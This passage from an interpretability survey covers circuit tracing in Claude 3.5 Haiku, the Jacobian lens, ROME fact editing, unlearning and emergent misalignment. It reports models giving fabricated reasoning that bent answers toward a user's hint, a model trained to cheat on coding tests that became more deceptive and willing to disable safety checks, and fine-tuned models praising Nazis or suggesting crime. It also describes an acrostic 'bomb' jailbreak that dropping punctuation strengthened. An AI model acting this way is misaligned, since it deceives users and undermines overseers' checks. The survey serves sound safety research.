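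That last point may be the most serious. Even if every word in a book is legible, the reader still has to follow the argument. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeats on 23 open models the test with the 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token, as Goodfire's picture would suggest, but the number they need still rises. Between the smallest and largest models in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number grows from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. That is an average of about 4,600 in each of the largest model's 62 layers. No person could read so many, though a large team of AI agents perhaps could. The study does not test the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

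Both sides may be right about different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons. One of her reasons is noise. If a hundred features are active at once in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and each disturbs the others by about 0.03 in a random direction, the disturbances add up to about 0.3, which is a lot for a neuron that has to detect whether a feature is present. The residual stream needs compression more, because it has to carry what every layer writes. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the residual stream, so their features would not be wrong if the MLP neurons turned out to have no superposition. Researchers could then study the neurons as a second set of parts, already present in the model.

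Those parts already have some practical value. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that using neurons to steer open models works about as well as trained methods and requires no training. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped to show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested, which are supposed to delete dangerous knowledge from a model, seem only to hide it.

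We don't yet know how far these findings hold on strange inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire's results rest on and proposes testing the same neurons on gibberish, on patterns that a model can learn only from its prompt, and on jailbreaks. Safety teams especially need a neuron's description to hold on the prompts that attackers write.

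## Tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches an answer

A list of a model's features or neurons does not show how the model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on the steps in between. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described a way to graph which features activate which others on a single prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. The researchers found intermediate steps that the model never wrote down, and they changed its answers by changing those steps. But they got a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In 2026 Anthropic added the Jacobian lens, a tool that needs less computation. It turns some of these hidden steps into words but does not show how the model computes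 them.

### From features to a graph

Sparse autoencoders describe the activations at one point in the network. To link the features at two points, researchers have to account for the MLPs in between, where a neuron's response to several inputs is not the sum of its responses to each. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

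If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the strengths of that layer's features are

a_ℓ = threshold(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

and the predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ adds up what the features of this layer and all earlier ones write there:

ŷ_ℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

E and D are weights that training adjusts, and the threshold sets a feature to zero if its input is too weak. Training reduces the squared error of the predictions, summed over all layers, plus a penalty for active features. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token.

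Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a set of ordinary one-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but if the original model builds up "Copenhagen" in stages, the graph doesn't show this.

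Once they have a transcoder, researchers trace a prompt in five steps:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. They put the transcoder in place of the MLPs and hold the attention patterns (how much each attention head takes from each earlier token) at their recorded values. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, they add the difference back as an error node, which nobody can interpret.
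3. They compute how much each active feature s contributes to each later feature t. The contribution is a_s × w_s→t, the strength of s times the total weight of the direct paths from s to t.
4. They prune the graph by removing the nodes and connections that matter least to the answer. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes may remain, so the researchers sort them by hand into groups with related meanings.
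5. They change some of the features in the original model and check whether the graph predicted the effects.

Because attention stays fixed, the contributions in step 3 add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for saying "Austin" turns on when its input exceeds 3. A "Texas" feature of strength 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2, a "say a capital" feature of strength 3 and weight 0.4 contributes 1.2, and an error node contributes 0.3. The total is 3.5, so the feature turns on. It would stay off without either "Texas" or "say a capital", because the total would be 1.5 without the first and 2.3 without the second.

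The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, which could reach the same answer in a different way from the original.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might reach this answer by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or by using a link between Dallas and Austin that it memorised from similar sentences in training.

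The graph showed the model using both two-step reasoning and a shortcut. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated features for saying the name of a capital. Texas and "say a capital" together activated "say Austin". The shortcut was a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues chose their feature labels and groups before testing them in Haiku itself, and the results matched the graph's predictions. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that were not capitals.

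The best test was to swap the features for one state with those for another. When the researchers replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt, they found features for California where the Texas features had been. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Suppressing features can change an answer simply by disrupting the model, but disruption alone is very unlikely to produce the capital of California. The researchers also swapped in places that were not US states, which required stronger activation, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into a circuit for states.

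Someone who already suspected a Texas step could have tested it without a transcoder, for example by copying activations from the Oakland prompt. Lindsey and colleagues accept that simpler tools may be enough to test an idea researchers already have. They value graphs mainly as a source of ideas, and expect mechanisms to become harder to guess as models become more capable. Training the transcoder takes a lot of resources, but afterwards an experienced researcher could sometimes spot the key mechanism in a graph within ten minutes, and usually understood the overall mechanism in one or two hours.

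### Rhymes, sums and invented working

Although Claude 3.5 Haiku writes one token at a time, it sometimes chooses a rhyme before starting the line. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model ended the line with "habit" and wrote a different middle to lead up to it. Making the same kind of change at any other position had no effect. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated "rabbit" or "green" on the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, so either Haiku does not always plan or the transcoder misses some of its plans.

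To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses two paths at once. One estimates the total as roughly 92, and the other gets the exact last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Combining the two results gives 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had learned both to add and to explain addition in training, which didn't require its explanation to match the method it used.

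Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but it gave 91, so the account is only approximate. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic questions. When Haiku completed a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helped it add 36 to 1959 to get the year, 1995. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the year to 1998.

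Such an account depends partly on the tool used to produce it. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how language models represent numbers and found evidence of something like the rotations in the modular addition network. Ameisen and colleagues regard their own features as coarse and fine versions of the same method, and admit that there may be a simpler way to divide it up.

A false explanation of 36 + 59 is harmless, but developers also read a model's chain of thought to check what it is doing. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases. In the first, Haiku worked out the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it did compute the square root of 64 as a step. In the second, it claimed to have used a calculator to find cos(23423), which it cannot work out directly. It had no calculator, and the graph showed no sign of any calculation, though the graph could have missed one.

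In the third case, the problem involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and the user said they had got 4 by hand. Haiku's working gave the cosine as 0.8, but it is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians. According to the graph, the model had divided the user's 4 by 5 so that the next line of working would give 4. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8.

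The researchers also tried hints with other answers, and each time Haiku wrote out steps that led to the answer in the hint. This test shows, without access to the model's internals, that the reasoning depended on the hint. The graph also shows how the hint affected the reasoning, but not why the model used it. The researchers already had a good idea of what they would find, and it would be harder to catch false reasoning that nobody suspects.

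Lindsey and colleagues also used graphs to find out why a safeguard failed. One jailbreak hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words and asked how to make one. Haiku spelled the word out, began to comply, and refused only when it started a new sentence. The graph suggested that it had assembled the word letter by letter without connecting it to a request for a weapon. Strongly activating a feature for making a bomb, just after the model had written the word, could make it refuse at once. Activating features for bombs in general never made refusal the most likely response. The diagnosis is precise, but a filter on the model's output would probably have caught this example with far less work. An attacker could also use the diagnosis, since asking the model to leave out punctuation, which delayed the new sentence, made the jailbreak somewhat more effective.

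### What the graphs leave out

A graph always reproduces the original model's output exactly on the prompt it describes, because the error nodes make up the difference. Without them, the replacement model is much less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues ran their largest replacement for an 18-layer research model on its own and found that, with the easiest tokens excluded, it chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The transcoder's average error in reconstructing MLP outputs was 21.7% for Haiku, compared with 11.5% for the research model.

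Sometimes the errors hide the steps researchers are looking for. In one test, a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. Transcoders handle unusual inputs worst, and attackers have good reason to use such inputs.

Holding attention fixed also means that the graph cannot show why the model attends to a particular earlier word. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" with a pair of attention heads like the one in the Harry Potter example. The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one, but not why the model attended to it. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer B to the letter B in the question,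 but did not show how the model had picked out 1945. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this made their graphs "essentially useless". Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, presented a way to explain attention patterns in terms of features and add the explanations to the graphs.

The tests in the original model are coarser than the graphs. Researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, tried several ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect. Across many pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues found a good but far from perfect rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence shown in the graph and the effect they measured. One layer after a change, the responses of the replacement model and the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the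 same direction. The differences grew considerably over later layers, so a graph is more trustworthy about a short step than about a long chain.

Even in the quarter of cases where the method succeeds, the published diagrams simplify what is left after pruning. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples a biased sample, limited to what their tools could detect. They also warn that a search that finds no dangerous reasoning is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

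Other researchers can now make their own graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced code for models with public weights, and the library covers small models in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, several groups have re-implemented the method. Outsiders cannot repeat the Haiku experiments because Anthropic has not published the model's weights. It is unclear whether researchers need transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did worse than transcoders, but later results from Arora and colleagues were more favourable to neurons.

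### Reading hidden steps with the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, an older technique for turning activations into words, takes the matrix that scores the model's vocabulary after the last layer and applies it to activations from the middle of the network. It takes almost no computation, but it assumes that directions mean the same thing in every layer, and its results are often unreadable in the earlier layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens to correct this.

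A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. In this case, each entry tells us how much one number in the final layer's list changes if one number in a middle layer's list rises slightly. Gurnee and colleagues computed such tables from 1,000 texts, for each position t and every position t′ from there to the end of the text, and averaged them to get a single matrix for each layer ℓ:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

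Averaging across texts separates a general tendency from an effect that appears in only one text. Suppose a small push in one direction consistently raises the score for "spider", by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in three texts, for an average of 0.2. A push in another direction raises the score by 0.6 in the first text but lowers it by 0.3 in each of the other two, so its average is 0 and it has no consistent link with "spider".

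To read an activation h, researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's usual final steps:

probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here W is the vocabulary matrix, norm rescales the list and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result ranks every token in the vocabulary, and the top ones are those the activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves the activation unchanged. The tuned lens is also related, but its matrix is trained to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the answer without the intermediate steps.

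In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then measured how much of the activation lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant" and swapped the two amounts, changing nothing else. The answer changed from 8 to 6. This experiment is similar to the Dallas one but uses no transcoder, and Gurnee and colleagues could easily repeat it on 50 prompts. The swap produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

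Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the numbers, as we would expect if the model identifies the animal first. If the direction for "spider" simply contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should work at the same depth. Arithmetic gave a similar result. While Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, then 42, then 49 reached the top of the lens's ranking at successively later layers.

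Part of the activations can be built from a small number of these word directions, and the researchers call this part the J-space. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the activations, but it affects this kind of reasoning far more than its size suggests. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers found a direction for the hidden step without using the lens, and split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they also stopped the change from spreading into the J-space.

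Other kinds of processing bypass the J-space. After Sonnet 4.5 had read a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that well-practised misconduct might also bypass the J-space, in which case the lens would not reveal it.

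Press coverage focused on the paper's comparison of the J-space to the "global workspace" that, in one theory of the human brain, makes information available for conscious thought. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) noted that the paper uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists known for work on that theory, discussed the comparison in an invited commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and the swaps would be just as informative without the comparison.

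Anthropic also asked for an outside assessment, *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which is largely favourable. The reviewer accepts that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and finds the swaps and the arithmetic especially convincing, but calls the lens a crude approximation to that memory that will miss some concepts and show others that are not there. The reviewer expects these errors to do more harm when researchers change activations than when they only read them. The reviewer's team also reproduced some of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. On some prompts, swapping the hidden step and swapping the answer worked about equally well, so those results do not rule out the sceptic's objection.

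One reader replied to the review with a test whose criteria they had set in advance. They used the lens to detect when a smaller Qwen model had followed a hint without saying so, much as Haiku did with the cosine. The lens scored 0.746 and a simple word-frequency classifier scored 0.690, a smaller gap than the reader had required. The lens did not produce the false alarms the reader had expected. This is a single informal test, but it is the right comparison, since counting words is much simpler than looking inside the model.

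In October 2026 Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey described an improved version, the J++ lens, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. The original lens gives every position in the 1,000 texts equal weight, although some add a lot of noise. The new version sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combines them using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor results. It also filters out meaningless tokens and traces effects back through the network using a different method, taken from a variant called the R-lens. In Anthropic's tests it found the hidden steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. It is still one matrix per layer, so researchers can use it wherever they used the original. They still have to recognise for themselves that "prompt" and "injection" in a list of words belong together.

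## Changing a stored fact and a learned character

Swapping the features for Texas and California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku changed one answer on one run. Someone correcting a model usually wants a change that lasts, and that affects every prompt it should and no others. Researchers have tried to change single facts this way by working out which weights store a fact and rewriting them, but knowing where a fact was stored turned out to be almost useless for choosing where to edit. They have also tried to correct a bad character that models can pick up from a few thousand training examples. They found a feature that turned the bad behaviour up and down, although the easiest fix did not require it.

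### Tracing a fact to a layer

Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", a GPT model answers "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know which activations supply that answer. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on each prompt:

1. In the clean run, they record all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, so the probability of "Seattle" drops.
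3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one clean activation, at one token and one layer, and let the rest of the computation follow from it.

The importance of that activation is its indirect effect:

indirect effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

On 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation recovered up to 8.7 of those points, with the best result at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name. When Meng and colleagues restored only what the MLPs had added there, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve a subject's properties at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the relevant property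 to the end of the sentence.

### Rewriting one association

To test this, Meng and colleagues tried to make a model locate the Space Needle in Paris by changing one weight matrix in one MLP. They treated the matrix, W, as a memory that maps a key k to a value v = Wk. The key is the pattern of neuron activations that the subject's name produces, and the value is what the MLP adds to the residual stream.

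The new key, k\*, is the average pattern at the end of "Space Needle" after a variety of random openings. The new value, v\*, comes from a search for the output that makes the model most likely to say "Paris", with a penalty for changing its idea of what kind of thing the Space Needle is. The edited matrix is then

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C is a table, estimated from Wikipedia text, of how large the entries of ordinary keys are and how they vary together. The added term is one column multiplied by one row, called a rank-one matrix, so the method is named Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME.

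If we multiply Ŵ by k\*, the added term comes to v\* − Wk\*, so the output is exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output moves by a fraction of the same change:

fraction = (C⁻¹k\* · k) / (C⁻¹k\* · k\*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that keys have only two entries, which vary independently around zero, and that the first is typically twice as large as the second. C then has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If k\* is (1, 1), then C⁻¹k\* is (0.25, 1). A subject with the key (1, 0) shares only the common entry with the Space Needle and receives 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the change. A subject with the key (0, 1) shares only the more distinctive entry and receives 80%. Without C, both would receive 50%. The formula therefore reduces the change to most other memories but increases it for those that most resemble the edited one.

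Meng and colleagues tested the method on 7,500 false statements. They counted how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, both on the original prompt and on rewordings. They also counted how often the correct answer was still more probable than the new one for similar subjects.

| GPT-2 XL | New answer, original prompt | New answer, reworded | Similar subjects still correct |
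|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method tested that did well on all three measures, but it had side effects. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model also wrote, falsely, that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. Edits also work in only one direction. Changing the Space Needle's location to Paris does not change what the model names as Seattle's iconic landmark, which needs a separate edit. Volunteers who compared samples found ROME's text more consistent with the new fact than text from limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent. Meng and colleagues offered the method as a way to study how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to update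 them.

### Does the location matter?

On average, ROME worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, the location causal tracing had identified. This looked like good evidence that Meng and colleagues had found where the model stores its facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the match held for individual facts.

Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly, and measured how much of the probability lost to noise each layer's MLPs could restore. For one prompt about the Space Needle, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 without noise and 0.001 with it. A layer that brought it back to 0.5 would score (0.5 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001), or 0.54. Many facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that editing methods normally change. The researchers then edited each fact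 at several layers to test whether editing worked better at the layers that restored more of the probability.

The trace did not predict how well an edit would succeed. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the trace raised this to 94.8%.

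ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and in many of these the choice of layer explained much less of the variation in edit success. Tracing still explained at most 3.2 percentage points more than the layer alone. It helped most on a task they had designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt. Even on that task, always editing the same early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

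They suggest this is because every layer adds to the same running list, so an edit at one layer can override what the others have written. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing shows where information travels on the way to an answer, not where an edit would work best.

This is a problem for the argument that understanding a model will make it controllable, because we may find the part that normally does something and still not know which part to change. Researchers also often support a claim about what a component does by editing it and showing that the behaviour changes. If the same edit would have worked almost anywhere, its success is little evidence about that component. Hase and colleagues still see some value in tracing, since it drew attention to the last token of the subject, and they think interpretability will probably improve editing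 eventually.

### Removing knowledge instead of hiding it

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) replied in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They confirmed that tracing was a poor guide, often no better than training the whole model, but attributed this to the kind of location it finds. Tracing ranks components by their effect on the final answer, which favours those that extract a fact and put it into words. Editing those components can leave the fact itself in place.

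Guo and colleagues looked for the earlier step where the model retrieves the fact. They gave the model athletes' names, trained probes to read each athlete's sport from the activations, and found the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers so that three models with 7 to 9 billion weights would name a different sport for some of the athletes.

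All the methods they compared could change the answer to the original prompt, so harder tests were needed to distinguish them. When the question became multiple choice, only the edits to the lookup layers still worked to a meaningful extent. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information after edits guided by tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probes showed that more could be recovered after the tracing-guided edits because the early layers still represented the original sport almost perfectly.

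This is good evidence that a better account of the mechanism can produce a better edit, but the advantage was smaller in other tests. When Guo and colleagues changed the stored fact for every athlete in a sport at once, most methods performed about equally well. The probes also relied on there being only three possible sports, so the researchers had to use a more laborious method to find the lookup layers for more varied facts.

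Concept erasure is more ambitious than fact editing because it aims to remove everything a model knows about a subject, or a whole ability such as helping to make a weapon. Barez and colleagues count it among the safety applications of mechanistic interpretability. However, a model that no longer gives an answer may still contain it. Guo and colleagues cite earlier studies that recovered "deleted" knowledge by rewording the question, reading the middle layers, retraining briefly, or just putting examples in the prompt. Shone and Dunlap's tests of unlearning methods showed that the problem remained in late 2026. A developer can reasonably claim that erasure has made knowledge harder to recover, but we have no method that reliably shows it is gone.

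### How bad code produced a bad character

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code, praising Nazis, giving dangerous medical advice and lying about facts. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. The effect seemed to disappear when the requests for the same code explained that it was for a security course, so the code alone could not be responsible.

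Betley and colleagues found the misbehaviour in 20% of answers to eight selected questions but only 6% of answers to a set of 48, as Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI investigated why this happens in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first showed that training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance had the same effect as training on bad code, and that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also had this effect, although a reward carries much less information than a written example. They took this as a sign that training was drawing on something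 the model already represented.

To find it, they compared the model before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-4o's middle layer:

1. They ran both versions on 44 questions that tend to elicit misbehaviour and recorded the average strength of each of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features.
2. They ranked the features by how much fine-tuning had strengthened them and kept the top 1,000.
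3. They steered the original model with each of these, and kept the ten that caused the most misbehaviour while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
4. They steered the misaligned models the opposite way, to check that this improved their behaviour, and read the texts that activated each feature most strongly.

The most notable of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role, so Wang and colleagues named it the toxic persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o behave like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned versions. Several of the other nine features had to do with sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. One of these sarcasm features made the model give false answers, whereas the toxic persona made it recommend more crimes without making it less accurate.

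The proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of people from its original training text. Bad advice is more likely to come from a bad character, so fine-tuning can easily fit the examples by strengthening that character, which also brings out the rest of its behaviour. Some of the reasoning models' chains of thought mentioned a "bad boy persona", which was unexpected support for this idea.

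*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison but also looks for features that fine-tuning has weakened, such as those for refusal, safety guidance and empathy. Strengthening these might help restore a misaligned model.

### What the feature was good for

The easiest way to restore good behaviour was to train the model a little more, without using the persona feature. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o version trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced the misaligned share of its answers to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. A similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than retraining on secure code did.

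The feature was more useful as a warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad data. The behavioural test showed no misalignment until the bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test, but on other tests it was more deceptive and more willing to disable safety checks.

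This was an easy case, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They knew what the bad behaviour was, had questions that brought it out, and were looking for the effects of a short period of training. When they repeated the first stage of the search without those questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features that had risen most. Someone would still have had to notice them and work out that they mattered.

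It is also unclear whether the autoencoder was necessary. Wang and colleagues note that Soligo and colleagues found a direction by subtracting the model's average activations on good answers from its average activations on bad ones. Adding this direction also caused misalignment, and removing it reduced misalignment. Wang and colleagues report that the autoencoder helped them find useful hypotheses faster than such methods did, which is a claim more about research speed than about control.

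### Steering towards evil during training

Anthropic's persona vectors, introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2025, are also differences of averages. To get a vector for evil, researchers compare a model's answers to the same questions under an "evil" system prompt and a helpful one, after discarding answers that do not fit their prompt. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that the distance fine-tuning moves a model along a persona vector correlates strongly with how much of the trait the model then shows. It also reports that developers can measure training data against the vector to flag suspicious datasets before using them.

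Chen and colleagues also proposed preventing the change by adding the evil vector to the activations throughout fine-tuning. Suppose the bad examples are easiest to fit when the activations reach 3 along the evil direction, on an invented scale. Normally, training changes the weights until they produce the 3. If steering produces it instead, the weights don't have to change, and the developer can remove the evil after training by removing the vector.

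The same arithmetic suggests that steering away from evil during training would backfire. If steering subtracts 2, the weights have to supply 5, and the model is worse than before once the steering stops. Nadaf reports an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which this seems to have happened. Steering a small model away from the persona during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They ran each condition only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

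*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared this preventive steering with other defences that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. Preventive steering was excellent at preventing emergent misalignment in ordinary fine-tuning, and the models remained coherent. But it has a serious drawback for a company whose customers pay for the model to learn something, because it made the models worse at learning the narrow task in the training data. In reinforcement learning, it could stop them from learning the task at all.

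The best defence overall was to mix ordinary, harmless examples into the training data. Kaczér and colleagues chose examples that a misaligned model predicted much less well than an aligned one did, and left out refusals because too many of them made the trained model's answers incoherent. They needed a few deliberately misaligned models to choose the examples, but did not have to examine those models' activations.

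*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes an even simpler counterpart to preventive steering. Researchers put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the system prompt during fine-tuning and left it out afterwards. The prompt made the bad examples unsurprising, and emergent misalignment fell substantially in three settings. Kaczér and colleagues found that the method worked well in a model with 32 billion weights but less well in one with 7 billion.

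Other researchers have tried to block the character instead of supplying it. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) identifies autoencoder features that control the misbehaviour and adds a penalty during fine-tuning if they grow stronger. This reduced emergent misalignment by 93% across six kinds of training data, but incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points and performance on the intended task fell by 4.14%.

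Nadaf went further and removed a small set of persona directions from the activations throughout training. Nadaf found these directions before any fine-tuning by having an open 14-billion-weight model read the same answers attributed first to a reckless speaker and then to a cautious one. Removing the directions cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This is strong causal evidence for the persona explanation, at least in the one model tested. The method is less impressive as a defence, because the model also completely failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on.

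### Whether the cures last

Most of these results come from short lists of standard questions, which can miss misbehaviour that only appears with a particular cue. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. The harmless data taught the model to behave well in some contexts but didn't remove the bad character. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate was 25% when a system prompt asked it to write its answers as Python strings.

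Inoculation had a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on facts about Hitler's life, with a system prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character. Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but they nearly always did with the original one. Some did so even when told never to adopt an unexpected character. The security-course result also needs revising, because GPT-4.1 models trained on that data behaved well on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions mentioned preparing materials for a class.

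Retraining on good examples held up better in this study. After retraining on 10,000 harmless conversations, a GPT-4o model previously trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python cue. Wang and colleagues did not test for such cues, so OpenAI's 120 examples may not do as well.

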